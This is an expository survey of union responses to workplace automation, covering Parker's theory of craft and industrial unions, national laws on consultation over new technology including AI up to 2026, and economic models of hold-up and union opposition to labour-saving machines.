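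Most of the journalists accepted extra money and moved to the new plant. The company sent its papers out by lorry because railway workers might have refused to carry them. SOGAT, the largest print union, told its members at newspaper wholesalers to boycott the titles. Recent laws had banned most sympathy action, so a court seized the union's assets. Pickets gathered outside the plant for a year. The strikers twice voted against compensation offers, but the unions gave up in February 1987, and the strikers received severance payments but no jobs. Other national newspapers soon adopted similar systems, mostly after negotiating redundancies.

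The New York printers had settled when only one publisher had shown that it could set type without them, whereas the London unions struck when their employer had a complete replacement for typesetting, printing and distribution ready to start. SOGAT's members included clerks, press-room assistants and distribution workers, but the move threatened nearly all of them, so their different jobs gave the union no reason to compromise.

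### One occupation or many

Parker has a general explanation for resistance like that of Big Six. When an employer automates one job in a plant, the people who do that job bear the loss. Their colleagues in other jobs may gain, because the employer becomes more profitable or their own work becomes more pleasant. Union leaders want to stay in office, so they tend to do what the typical member wants. Parker therefore expects unions that represent only the threatened occupation to resist automation, because almost all their members want to fight, and unions that represent the whole plant to accommodate it, because most of their members would lose pay in a strike and gain little by winning.

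His contrasting case is the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and its industrial unions between 1954 and 1969. Congress held nine days of hearings on automation in 1955, and no witness from labor or management opposed it. The next year George Meany, the federation's president, declared that "labor welcomes these technological changes". Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, expected automation to eliminate unskilled and semi-skilled jobs but also to raise the level of skill in factories and offices. Union leaders generally hoped it would remove drudgery.

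The federation wanted employers to consult unions in advance, cut jobs by attrition, and pay for retraining, severance and early retirement. During the 1960s it put more emphasis on federal measures, such as better unemployment insurance, public-service jobs and free community college. These would have moved much of the cost from the automating firm to the taxpayer.

Parker's evidence on the typographers is detailed, because the members voted on so many contracts.

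| Year | What the contract did | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Gave members the new work, but approved no installations | 657 | 60 | 92 percent |
| 1961 | Set rules for some new equipment | 3,798 | 3,548 | 52 percent |
| 1963 | Allowed some outside tape | 2,562 | 1,763 | 59 percent |
| 1965 | Gave the union a veto | 442 | 28 | 94 percent |
| 1970 | Kept the veto | 293 | 8 | 97 percent |
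| 1974 | Allowed automation, with jobs for life | 1,009 | 41 | 96 percent |

In both 1961 and 1963, the members had rejected a contract before they approved one. The pattern supports Parker, but the contracts also covered pay, and turnout varied too much for exact comparisons.

His evidence on the industrial unions is weaker. The AFL-CIO did not negotiate with employers, and its pamphlets record what leaders chose to say in public. Parker acknowledges that he found no direct evidence that members put pressure on those leaders. The federation also included craft unions, among them the typographers. A better test would compare a broad union and a narrow one facing the same machines. New York's newspapers nearly provided that test, because the Newspaper Guild represented reporters, clerks and sales staff. In 1965 it struck the *Times*, partly over automation, and won job protection and the right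 to approve equipment that affected its members. Parker counts the Guild as closer to a craft union because it excluded production workers, but if a union with that many occupations counts as narrow, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

The Pacific longshoremen are a more serious difficulty for Parker's argument. They did one kind of work, and in 1960 they sold employers the right to use machinery almost without restriction. Parker allows for an exception where most of a union's members expect to keep their jobs. This covers the longshoremen, who were promised that jobs would be cut only through attrition, as well as the typographers of 1974 and their predecessors at the linotype. But if a job guarantee could persuade 96 percent of a militant craft union to accept automation, the employer's offer may matter more than the number of occupations in the union. Atlantic longshoremen did the same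 work as those on the Pacific but resisted for longer, so occupation cannot explain the difference.

Workers in a single occupation do not always have the same interests either. Symphony players and famous bandleaders earned money from records, while other musicians lost work because of records. Recording artists observed Petrillo's ban partly because the union could expel them, which would bar them from the unionised halls and clubs where most earned their living. Big Six took a gentler approach. It opened training to all its members, kept wages equal for every method of typesetting, and did not let publishers base layoffs on which method a worker used. Without these rules, the men who learned the new machines might have stopped supporting the rest.

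Parker's theory explains more convincingly why a broad union might accept automation without such a guarantee, since most of its members do not need one, though some do. From 1976 the typographers' national union and the Newspaper Guild discussed a merger, which the typographers' executive board rejected in 1981. By then the new computer jobs at newspapers were either covered by the Guild or non-union. A combined union could have tried to move compositors into those jobs, but compositors would have been a minority of its members, and the others might not have been willing to strike for them.

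## Legal rights to notice and negotiation over new technology, from the 1970s to 2026

New York's typographers held a veto over computers for nine years because they could stop a newspaper from appearing by going on strike. During the 1970s several countries gave workers rights over new technology that depended less on a threat to strike. Employers had to tell workers' representatives about a planned system and discuss it with them before introducing it. In Norway, Sweden and Canada these representatives come from a union. In Germany they sit on a works council, which the workplace's employees elect and which has legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent.

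| Rule | What triggers it | Notice | Can workers hold up the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1975 agreement | A computer system that affects employees | Before managers carry out their decision | No |
| Sweden, 1976 act | A significant change to the business or to working conditions | Before the decision | Until talks end |
| Germany, 1972 act, monitoring | Technology that can monitor employees | Before introduction | Until the council consents or a conciliation board rules |
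| Germany, 1972 act, restructuring | A major change that may harm much of the workforce | In good time | Sometimes, until talks end |
| Canada, 1972 amendment | New equipment likely to affect a significant number of union-covered employees | 120 days | Until talks and conciliation end, and then by striking |

### Norway and Sweden

Norway's rule began as a 1975 agreement between the national federations of unions and employers. In the early 1970s, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union had worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study the planning and control systems that its members' employers were installing. The agreement required employers to explain systems in language a non-specialist could understand, and it let employees elect a "data shop steward" to deal with computing. A 1977 law on the working environment also gave employees the right to take part in designing such systems.

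The agreement is still in force as a supplement to NHO's *Basic Agreement* (2018), the main contract between Norway's employers and unions. Norsk Flytekniker Organisasjon's *Rammeavtale om teknologisk utvikling og datamaskinbaserte systemer* is the version for aircraft technicians. It applies to the design, introduction and use of technology, including automation, and gives workers a chance to influence a system but no power to refuse it.

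Nygaard estimated in 1980 that technology agreements covered 90 percent of Norwegian workplaces, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*. An agreement did not guarantee that employee representatives took part in introducing new technology. Nearly half of the 1,182 employers surveyed by Fafo (2023), a research institute, answered that representatives had not, according to slides by the lawyers' union Juristforbundet. Some of those workplaces may have had no representatives. Fafo's *Forskerforbundets tillitsvalgtbarometer 2025* (2025), a survey of representatives in a researchers' union, found that those who dealt with managers both formally and informally were more likely to think managers listened to them. But managers who listen may also hold more informal talks, so the talks may not explain the difference.

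AI makes it harder to tell when the duty to consult begins, because suppliers keep adding features to software that employers already own. *KI og medbestemmelse* (2026), a guide from the Norwegian state-sector union NTL, therefore advises representatives to make AI a standing item in meetings with the employer and to demand a say in purchases and updates.

Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976) requires an employer with a union contract to open talks on its own initiative before it decides on a significant change. If the local talks fail, the union can demand a second round with its national organisation. The employer may act before the talks are finished only for extraordinary reasons, and an employer that breaks the rule owes damages, including for non-financial harm. But either side can end the talks by written notice once it has met its duty to negotiate.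 Verksamt's official guidance for businesses, *Trade unions and the Co-Determination in the workplace Act*, states that the final decision is always the employer's.

The act gives unions one veto relevant to automation, which covers work given to outsiders. The employer must negotiate first, and the union can forbid the arrangement if it would break the law, the contract or accepted practice in the industry. The veto applies to people who do the work without becoming employees, so a company that moves its customer calls to a contractor could face it, but one that buys a chatbot to answer those calls probably would not.

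The act also encouraged employers and unions to sign further agreements on sharing decisions, but the main one for private industry came only in 1982. When the two sides dispute such an agreement, the union's interpretation normally applies until a court rules. The Pacific longshoremen had accepted the opposite arrangement in 1960, under which the employer could set the number of workers at once and the union had to argue afterwards. Nyström (2020) considers Swedish co-determination talks important for workplace conditions, but evidence of how often they have changed a technology is much harder to find.

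### Germany's works councils

German works councils have their strongest power over technology that can monitor employees. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act of 1972 requires the council's consent before an employer introduces it. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The section refers to devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance, but since the 1970s courts have applied it to any device capable of doing so. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the rule covers far more than its drafters could have foreseen. A council can also use its power of consent to seek concessions on training or jobs.

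The works council has less power over job losses. When a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change to the business, sections 111 and 112 require it to negotiate with the council over whether and how to make the change, and over a "social plan" to compensate those who lose by it. The conciliation board can usually impose the social plan but can only mediate over the change itself. Some regional courts will stop an employer from going ahead before the talks end, while others leave the workers to claim compensation later. Similarly, the telegraphers on the Chicago and North Western won generous layoff terms in 1962 but no control over the number of layoffs.

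Germany amended the act to address AI in 2021. When a council has to assess an AI system, the law now presumes that it needs an outside expert, whom the employer pays. Employers must include AI in the plans they discuss with the council, and the council's rights over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also apply when an AI system draws up the guidelines. The amendment did not give councils a general veto over AI.

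Courts have begun to settle how these rights apply together. Albrecht (2026), in *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb*, quotes a decision of Cologne's labour appeal court on 31 August 2026. A railway company planned to merge departments and install new software, including AI, which would lead to dismissals and transfers. The court held that a single conciliation board could not deal with both the restructuring and the introduction of the AI systems if either side objected. Such a board can only mediate over a restructuring but can make binding decisions on monitoring, so it could otherwise use that power to force or prevent the restructuring.

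The court thought the council probably still has consent rights over the software, but that these come later, once the restructuring talks have succeeded or failed and it is clear which systems the company will use. This order favours the employer, because the company may already have settled how many people it will keep by the time the council can withhold its consent. The council can still delay the software, which an employer that has already cut staff may urgently need.

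In January 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a works council could not block ChatGPT where employees used it through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, France, suspended a company's AI tools because the company had started a pilot while it was still consulting its works council. French works councils cannot veto such tools, but the company had to finish the consultation before using them.

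German employers want to limit these rights. They complain that co-determination is often too slow and sometimes goes too far, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), and want more freedom to act in crises and restructuring, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the proposals, as dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reported the next day. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the German union federation DGB calls instead for new co-determination rules for AI. In December 2026 the DGB and the national employers' federation, the BDA, agreed on a joint position about AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

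Works councils and companies are writing local AI agreements. Bitkom's industry guide, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), and a model text from the research centre HUMAINE, *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), offer help. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, the labour lawyer Klengel (2026) thinks that councils are doing their best, but that AI will need standards covering more than one company in the medium term.

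### Canada reopens the contract

Canadian law generally forbids strikes while a contract is in force, so an employer could once install a machine halfway through a contract without having to bargain over it until the contract expired. In 1964 railway workers walked out anyway when Canadian National planned to run trains through towns where crews had always changed. Justice Samuel Freedman investigated and recommended that a railway need the union's agreement for such a change during a contract. Parliament adopted a milder rule in 1972. Mitchell's *The Problem Posed by Technological Change to Industrial Relations* compares this rule with Freedman's proposal.

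The rule, now in the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), applies to federally regulated industries such as railways, banks and telecommunications. An employer must give 120 days' written notice of a technological change likely to affect the job security or working conditions of a significant number of employees covered by a union contract. The notice must state what the change is, when it will happen, roughly how many employees it will affect and how it will affect them. On request, the employer must also explain its reasons and name the employees likely to be affected first.

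Suppose a bank gives notice on 1 January that it will automate a call centre on 1 May. The union has 30 days to ask the federal labour board for permission to reopen the contract. The board can grant it if the change is likely to substantially harm a significant number of employees. Once the union applies, the bank must wait for the board's decision before installing the system. If the board grants permission, the bank must keep waiting until the two sides settle or exhaust bargaining and conciliation, which may take until well after 1 May. If they do not settle, the bank can go ahead and the union can strike, even though the contract has not expired.

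If the bank gave no notice, the board could halt the change for up to 120 days, reinstate workers who had lost their jobs and order back pay. These remedies are stronger than Swedish damages because they can undo some of what the employer has done.

The procedure does not apply if the employer gave notice before the last round of bargaining, if the contract has its own way of settling disputes over new technology, or if the contract helps workers adjust and expressly excludes the statutory rules. These exemptions are sensible where a union has won something better, but a weak union may give up its statutory rights for little in return.

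The threshold can also cause disputes. "Technological change" means equipment or material "of a different nature or kind" from what the employer used before, together with a related change in how the employer operates. A call-centre robot seems to meet this definition, but an AI feature added in an update to the bank's existing software is less certain to, even if it replaces as many people. Provincial laws have their own tests. In British Columbia, according to Mondaq's *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, employers must give 60 days' notice of any measure that affects a significant number of employees and try in good faith to agree on an adjustment plan, so the union doesn't have to prove that a machine was the cause.

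A survey from around 1979, described by Peitchinis, suggests that Canadian managers commonly introduced new technology without formal notice or consultation. One union officer complained that they kept quiet until a change was "an accomplished fact". Many of the unions surveyed came under provincial law, however, so their answers are limited evidence of how well the federal rule worked.

### Britain relies on voluntary agreements

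British unions had no comparable law and tried to win the same rights by contract. In 1979 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), their national federation, published a checklist for "new technology agreements". The TUC recommended that employers introduce new technology only with union agreement and provide full information beforehand. It also recommended that they avoid redundancies, retrain staff, shorten hours and not use computers to measure individual performance.

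TUC policy had implied that unions should share in deciding how employers designed and used new technology, but most of the resulting agreements fell well short of that. Markey (1982), in *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain*, found that unions generally treated them as productivity deals, in which members accepted a machine in exchange for better pay or grading. Only a few white-collar unions negotiated on the broader basis, and Markey attributed this mainly to their unusual structure, bargaining power and membership.

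Unions had practical reasons for bargaining over pay. Shop stewards were experienced in negotiating rates and grades, but few could assess a computer system. Many employers bought finished systems, so the supplier had made the main design choices before the union heard about them. Unemployment was rising steeply and passed three million in 1982, so it was dangerous to delay an investment that might keep a workplace open. According to Markey, most unions also went along with employers who were trying to get through the recession with minimal investment in new technology.

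A union that wins a higher grade for word-processor operators still gains something for them, and a similar approach had served the Lancashire spinners well. But the spinners' piece-rate lists raised their pay each time a mule ran faster, whereas a regrading raises the operators' pay only once and does nothing for those whom the next system replaces.

### The American duty to bargain

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". An employer normally cannot change these "mandatory subjects" until the two sides have bargained to agreement or deadlock. On other lawful subjects, such as advertising or product design, either side may refuse to bargain. A union's influence over automation therefore depends partly on whether the decision in question is a mandatory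 subject.

The Supreme Court widened the first category in *Fibreboard* (1964). A manufacturer in Emeryville, California, had dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work more cheaply. The Court held that the company should have bargained over the decision, because it had not invested capital or changed its basic operation, and a union might have helped it to cut labour costs. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but tried to limit the ruling. He listed investment in labour-saving machinery among the decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", over which an employer need not bargain.

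In *First National Maintenance* (1981) the Court moved towards Stewart's view. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home in a fee dispute and dismissed its 35 employees there. The Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons. When a decision about the scope of a business eliminates jobs, the employer must bargain over it only if the benefit of bargaining to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects of the closure, such as severance pay, and early enough for the talks to matter. The Court expressly left automation for later cases and has not settled the question since.

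An American insurer might want an AI system to handle claims calls halfway through a three-year union contract. If the contract bans the system or guarantees the clerks' jobs, the insurer cannot override those terms without the union's consent. If a management-rights clause lets the insurer introduce technology as it sees fit, the union may already have given up its right to bargain over the decision. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, changed its test for how specific the clause must be in 2019 and again in 2024, and the question is still disputed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that employers are seeking such clauses so that they can respond as AI develops. Adam Forman, a management lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that employers with these clauses would still have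 to give notice and discuss the effects.

If the contract does not cover the matter, each side can cite *Fibreboard*. The union can compare the AI supplier to the maintenance contractor, because the insurer would pay a monthly fee for the same work, with little capital investment, mainly to reduce labour costs. The insurer can answer that software is labour-saving machinery in Stewart's sense and that the company is changing how it handles claims. The union's comparison seems stronger for a subscription service that takes over existing calls than for a system around which the insurer rebuilds its whole business. If the system also records and scores the remaining clerks, the union can cite the labour board's 1997 ruling that hidden surveillance cameras were a mandatory subject of bargaining.

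Whether or not the insurer must bargain over the decision to use the software, it should expect to bargain over layoffs, severance, retraining and workloads. But most American contracts forbid strikes during their term, so the union may have little leverage. The usual penalty for failing to discuss the effects of layoffs is limited back pay of at least two weeks, which is small compared with a year's savings from the software. A Canadian bank in the same position would have to wait before introducing the software and might face a legal strike.

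### The European duty to inform

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work, whether or not the workplace has a union. An amendment has postponed this duty, along with the other high-risk rules for employment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The German union federation, DGB (2026), had opposed an open-ended delay.

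The duty applies only to high-risk AI. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that the act generally classes AI as high-risk when it carries out an employer's functions, such as choosing whom to promote, with an exception for systems that do not significantly affect the human decision. The duty would therefore cover a program that ranks translators for dismissal, but normally not one that does the translating and leaves the employer needing fewer translators. It also requires only that workers be informed, so those who want to negotiate have to rely on national law. A separate EU directive of 2002 does require consultation in larger workplaces over decisions likely to change work substantially, whatever the technology.

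European data-protection law may restrict some uses of AI more than the duty to inform does. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was only symbolic. The right protects workers from being dismissed by an algorithm, but it does not stop an employer from making them redundant because an algorithm can do their work.

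### Proposals for reform in the United States

American reformers focus on getting more workers into unions, since only about a tenth have one. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* in November 2026. The paper argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them win protection. It recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would fine employers for breaking labour law and let arbitrators settle a new union's first contract if talks stall. The institute's earlier *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also proposed banning the most harmful uses of AI.

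Business groups have long opposed the PRO Act, partly because it could let an outside arbitrator impose terms that a company had not accepted. Employers object to detailed AI clauses because they do not know what the technology will do in two years and want to be free to change course. A contract that names particular tools could become obsolete before it expires, but rules on notice or severance can be written without naming any.

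The bill is unlikely to become law soon. In *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act*, published by In These Times in December 2026, supporters placed their hopes in the incoming Democratic Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill. It would also leave unchanged the distinction between bargaining over decisions and bargaining over their effects. More workers would gain the right to bargain, but not necessarily over whether their employer automates.

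The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) propose bargaining across whole industries instead. This would cover workers whose company has no union and, as on the Pacific docks, hold competing firms to the same terms so that they couldn't undercut each other. Small firms might object, as small dock companies did, to an agreement negotiated by larger competitors.

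## Economic models of union resistance, 1984–2010

Swedish and Canadian employers often have to talk to a union before they install new technology. In economic models of unions, this timing can determine whether an employer invests at all. A firm that bargains only after buying a machine risks hold-up, where the union can demand higher wages because the money is already spent, even if it has no objection to machines. Other models describe when a union would want to keep a machine out to protect its members' jobs.

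### A machine that nobody buys

Suppose a machine costs 100 and adds 150 to a firm's revenue over its lifetime. The firm and its workers have a gain of 50 to share. But once the firm has paid for the machine, it cannot get the 100 back, and the union can threaten to strike unless its members receive part of the 150. If they get half, the firm keeps 75 and loses 25 on the investment. A firm that foresees this does not invest, and the workers gain nothing.

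Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that any union power reduces investment if wage contracts do not bind, because the firm acts as if capital cost more than its price. Say that a machine costs *p*, that the firm could resell it for *s*, and that the union gets a share *u* of whatever the two sides would lose if talks broke down. The firm will buy the machine only if it adds revenue of at least

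(p − u × s) / (1 − u).

With a price of 100, no resale value and a union share of one half, the threshold for buying the machine is 200. If the firm could resell the machine for 60, the threshold would fall to 140, and the firm would buy the machine in the example. Hold-up is therefore a bigger danger for custom-built equipment than for lorries, which are easier to resell.

A union can have so much bargaining power that its own members lose. If the workers could claim a quarter of the revenue, they would receive 37.5, and the firm would keep 112.5 and buy the machine. At one third the firm just breaks even, and at any higher share it doesn't buy the machine and the workers get nothing. Most firms can buy fewer machines rather than none, so the damage in Grout's model is more gradual, but beyond some level, more power still leaves the union worse off.

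The two sides can avoid hold-up by agreeing beforehand on how to divide the gains. If the union accepts 25, the firm spends 125, gains 25 and buys the machine. But the contract has to leave the firm enough to cover the machine's cost. In the 1960s New York's typographers demanded half of the wages that a typesetting computer would save the *New York Post*. According to Time's *Unions*, the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, said the paper could not afford such a "tribute" and got rid of the computer. Giving up half of the gross saving may have left the paper too little to pay for the machine, although Schiff objected to any payment while the paper was short of money. A fixed sum, like the one in the Pacific dock agreement of 1960, is less likely to cause this problem.

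A contract helps only if the firm can rely on it. British law long prevented firms from suing a union that broke an agreement, and Cardullo, Conti and Sulis (2015), in *Sunk Capital, Unions and the Hold-Up Problem*, note the connection with Grout's argument. A contract may also expire too soon. Suppose the machine brings in 30 a year for five years, and the union agrees to take 5 a year. Under a two-year contract, the firm keeps 50 before the contract ends. If the union then claims half of the revenue, the firm keeps 15 a year for the remaining three years. Its total is 95, so it does not invest. A three-year contract would leave it with 105. So would a two-year contract under which the union took nothing until it expired. These arrangements help little with a machine that nobody foresaw when the two sides signed.

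Firms have other ways to protect themselves. *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages* (Card, Devicienti and Maida, 2013) mentions bargaining over wages and investment together, borrowing to invest so that lenders have a claim on the firm, and threatening to abandon a project before it is finished. Many firms in Italy's Veneto region began moving production to Eastern Europe in the 1990s, and anecdotal evidence suggests that some won wage concessions by threatening to invest there instead.

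Card and colleagues then looked for hold-up in Veneto's earnings records and company accounts. If workers share a firm's gains only after it has covered the cost of its capital, firms with more capital should pay less than others with the same value added per worker. If workers can hold the firm up completely, the amount of capital should make no difference. Firms with more capital did pay less, by about as much as expected if capital costs were fully deducted first. Workers were therefore sharing in profits, apparently without discouraging investment, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out some hold-up.

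Cardullo and colleagues found clearer signs of hold-up in manufacturing across OECD countries between 1980 and 2000. They assumed that equipment is hard to resell in industries where American firms buy little of it second-hand. A rise in the share of workers under union agreements from about Britain's level to about Spain's was associated with a fall in investment per worker that was 13 percentage points larger in transport equipment than in leather goods, where capital is easier to resell. The effect was stronger in countries that did not regulate strikes during a contract and had no binding arbitration. It was not statistically significant in countries where governments regularly made economic policy with unions and employers. Hold-up would produce this pattern, but these groups of countries also differ in many other ways.

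Even if hold-up discourages individual firms from investing, it need not reduce the economy's total capital. *Trade Unions, Non-Binding Wage Agreements, and Capital Accumulation* (Devereux and Lockwood, 1989) models an economy in which the young work and the old own the capital. In the model, unions shift income towards the young, who save part of it, so stronger unions can increase total capital.

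### Cheaper products and the number of jobs

Whether a machine costs jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that labour is a firm's only cost, that wages stay fixed and that prices follow costs. A machine that reduces the labour in each unit by 20 percent then reduces the price by 20 percent too. If the elasticity is *e*, sales grow by a factor of 0.8^(−e), and each unit needs 0.8 times as much labour as before, so

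new employment = old employment × 0.8^(1 − e).

| Elasticity of product demand | Change in output | Workers, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12 percent | 894 |
| 1 | +25 percent | 1,000 |
| 2 | +56 percent | 1,250 |

The same machine costs 106 jobs in one industry and creates 250 in another.

Most firms have costs other than labour, which makes job losses more likely. If labour is half of the total cost, a machine that saves 20 percent of the labour lowers the price by only 10 percent, and employment grows only if the elasticity of demand is above 2.1. If the machine saves 20 percent of the work of a single craft whose pay is a fifth of the total cost, the price falls by 4 percent. The elasticity would then have to be about 5.5 to preserve that craft's jobs, and higher still when the cost of the machine is included.

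A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does, because it can take customers from competitors. Suppose the firm in the table's last row is one of ten, and each worker originally makes one unit. Its output rises from 1,000 units to about 1,560, and 500 of the extra units replace sales by the other nine firms. The firm with the machine adds 250 jobs, which is a gain for a union that represents only its workers. The other firms need 500 fewer workers, so a union covering all ten firms loses 250 jobs overall.

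### Which unions stand to lose

Dowrick and Spencer (1994), in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, turned this reasoning into a general three-stage model. A union that seeks both higher pay and more jobs first decides whether it wants a technology that would make its members slightly more productive. Wages then stay fixed, are set by the union, or are bargained over by the two sides. Finally, competing firms choose their output and employment. Dowrick and Spencer put wages after the technology decision because they thought firms and unions often cannot make credible promises about future pay. The union therefore cannot demand a guaranteed raise in return for its consent.

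If wages are fixed, the union favours the machine when labour demand is elastic, meaning that a 1 percent wage increase would eliminate more than 1 percent of jobs, and opposes it when labour demand is inelastic. If the union can bargain over wages afterwards, it may win a raise that makes up for some lost jobs, so its attitude also depends on how much it values pay relative to jobs. Dowrick and Spencer's benchmark is a union that maximises "rent", the total pay its members receive above what they could earn elsewhere. When they assume that product demand is a straight line, such a union never opposes a machine. A union does so only if it puts more weight on jobs than the benchmark union does, and most unions put that much weight on jobs in a survey of research that they cite.

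In this straight-line case, a 1 percent rise in productivity at one of *n* firms changes the well-being of that firm's union by

(g − 1) + (g + 1) × n × v / (a − v) percent,

if the other firms have no unions. Here *g* is the weight on pay, which is 1 for a rent-maximising union and lower for one more concerned about jobs. The price at which nobody would buy the product is *a*, and *v* is what the labour in one unit would cost at the wage members could earn elsewhere. For a union covering the whole industry, with every firm adopting the technology, *n* in the formula becomes 1. The table sets *a* at 100 and *v* at 20.

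| Weight on pay | Union covering the industry | Union at one of two firms | Union at one of four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

A union with a weight of 0.5 would give up 2 percent of its members' pay premium for 1 percent more jobs. Such a union opposes the machine if it represents the whole industry but welcomes the machine if it represents workers at a single firm. The formula does not include the union's bargaining strength, and Dowrick and Spencer conclude that unions resist because they fear job losses, not because they are powerful.

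A union gains less from its firm's new technology if workers at competing firms also have unions, because those workers can accept lower wages to help their own employers keep up. Dowrick and Spencer expected craft unions to be more hostile than a union covering a whole firm, because crafts depend on one another and demand for any one craft's labour is usually less elastic. They also speculated that a national federation would be friendlier than an industry union, because its members buy the cheaper products as well as making them. Unions organised at an intermediate level would then be the most hostile. Unemployment insurance should soften opposition at any level, because workers who lost their jobs would lose less income.

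The evidence they cite fits parts of this argument but does not test it. Six of eight estimates of industry-wide labour demand gave an elasticity below 0.5, which suggests that an industry-wide union often has reason to worry. But a 1984 survey of 775 British plants found that union representatives strongly resisted technical change at only 6 percent of them and slightly resisted it at another 27 percent.

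The model also leaves out the pace of work, workers' control over their jobs, and differences in age. Huetsch later modelled unions that make it costly for firms to adjust their workforce, so firms respond to automation by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing existing workers. Such unions reduce older workers' losses from automation in the affected occupations by up to 4 percent of their long-run consumption, but increase the losses of people who enter those occupations during the transition. A model in which the union considers only its total number of jobs cannot represent this conflict between incumbent workers and newcomers.

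### Foreign trade, job protection and income support

Lommerud, Meland and Straume (2006), in *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, found that cheaper trade can give a union more reason to oppose new machines, even though a firm with outdated technology could lose customers to foreign competitors. In their model, two firms in different countries sell in both markets, and a union sets wages at one of them. When tariffs or transport costs fall, the unionised firm loses some sales at home but usually gains more abroad, so it needs more workers.

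Suppose it used to employ 1,000 people, and a 10 percent wage rise would have eliminated 100 jobs. With more exports it employs 1,250, and the same rise still eliminates 100 jobs, now only 8 percent of the total. Labour demand has become less elastic, so a machine that would previously have left employment unchanged now reduces it.

This result depends on trade in both directions. If only the foreign firm exports, cheaper trade takes customers from the unionised firm and makes its union less likely to oppose machines. If the two firms' products are nearly identical, the result also requires the home market to be less than twice the size of the foreign one. The effect can be modest. With the numbers from the last table and two markets of equal size, the union opposes the machine if its weight on pay is below 0.27 when trade costs 20 per unit, and below 0.33 when that cost is removed.

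Lommerud and colleagues also found that a union is more likely to oppose further improvements if its employer already has better technology than the foreign firm. This might help countries that are behind catch up. They acknowledge that their model fits the Luddites poorly. In the model, opposition grows when labour is in demand, whereas the Luddites broke machines during a slump. A riot also needs only some of the workers, not a union that represents them all.

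Governments can influence union attitudes by protecting workers' jobs or by supporting those who lose them. "Flexicurity", a policy most often associated with Denmark, combines weak protection against dismissal with good unemployment benefits and retraining. Lommerud and Straume's *Employment protection versus flexicurity* (2010) examines how each part affects the adoption of technology. Its model has two periods, and a labour-saving machine becomes available in the second. In one version the union can veto the machine, and in another it can only set wages while the firm decides whether to invest.

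Suppose the machine again saves 20 percent of the labour in each unit, and the firm has no competitors. The table shows what their equations imply when dismissing a worker costs more, or when workers can expect a higher income outside the firm. The firm's gain from the machine, before paying for it, is scaled to 100 in the first row.

| Income outside the firm | Cost of each dismissal | Union opposes the machine if its weight on pay is below | Firm's gain from the machine |
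|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.64 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.40 | 87 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.46 | 134 |

Protection against dismissal makes the union more willing to accept the machine because fewer members lose their jobs, but it also makes the machine less profitable because the firm cannot shrink its workforce as cheaply. Higher income available outside the firm makes both the union and the firm more willing to adopt the machine. Members lose less if they are dismissed, and the union sets higher wages, which makes a labour-saving machine more valuable to the firm. Income support therefore looks like the safer policy for a government that wants faster adoption, since weakening job protection could backfire where unions can block machines.

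In the model, dismissal costs are mostly paperwork and procedure. Lommerud and Straume note that the results may change if severance pay makes up much of the cost, because it raises the outside income of workers who leave. The choice between the two policies also affects who pays, since employers fund job protection and taxpayers fund much of income support.

### Two opposite predictions about broad unions

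Dowrick and Spencer expected industry-wide unions to be especially hostile to machines, while Parker expected industrial unions to accept them. The predictions differ partly because Dowrick and Spencer were considering how many firms a union covers, and Parker how many occupations. Both theories imply that a union of every welder in the car industry would tend to resist a welding robot, and that a union of all the workers at one car plant would be more accommodating. They conflict over a union that represents all occupations at all firms, as the United Auto Workers tried to do.

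The main cause is that Dowrick and Spencer treat workers as interchangeable. Suppose a machine eliminates 1,060 of an industry's 10,000 jobs, as it would with an elasticity of 0.5. In their model, the union counts those jobs as a loss to the membership as a whole and opposes the machine unless higher pay makes up for it. In Parker's theory, the losses fall on one occupation, and the other 89 percent of members can outvote it. A strike would also cost those members pay, whereas Dowrick and Spencer's union can refuse a machine at no cost.

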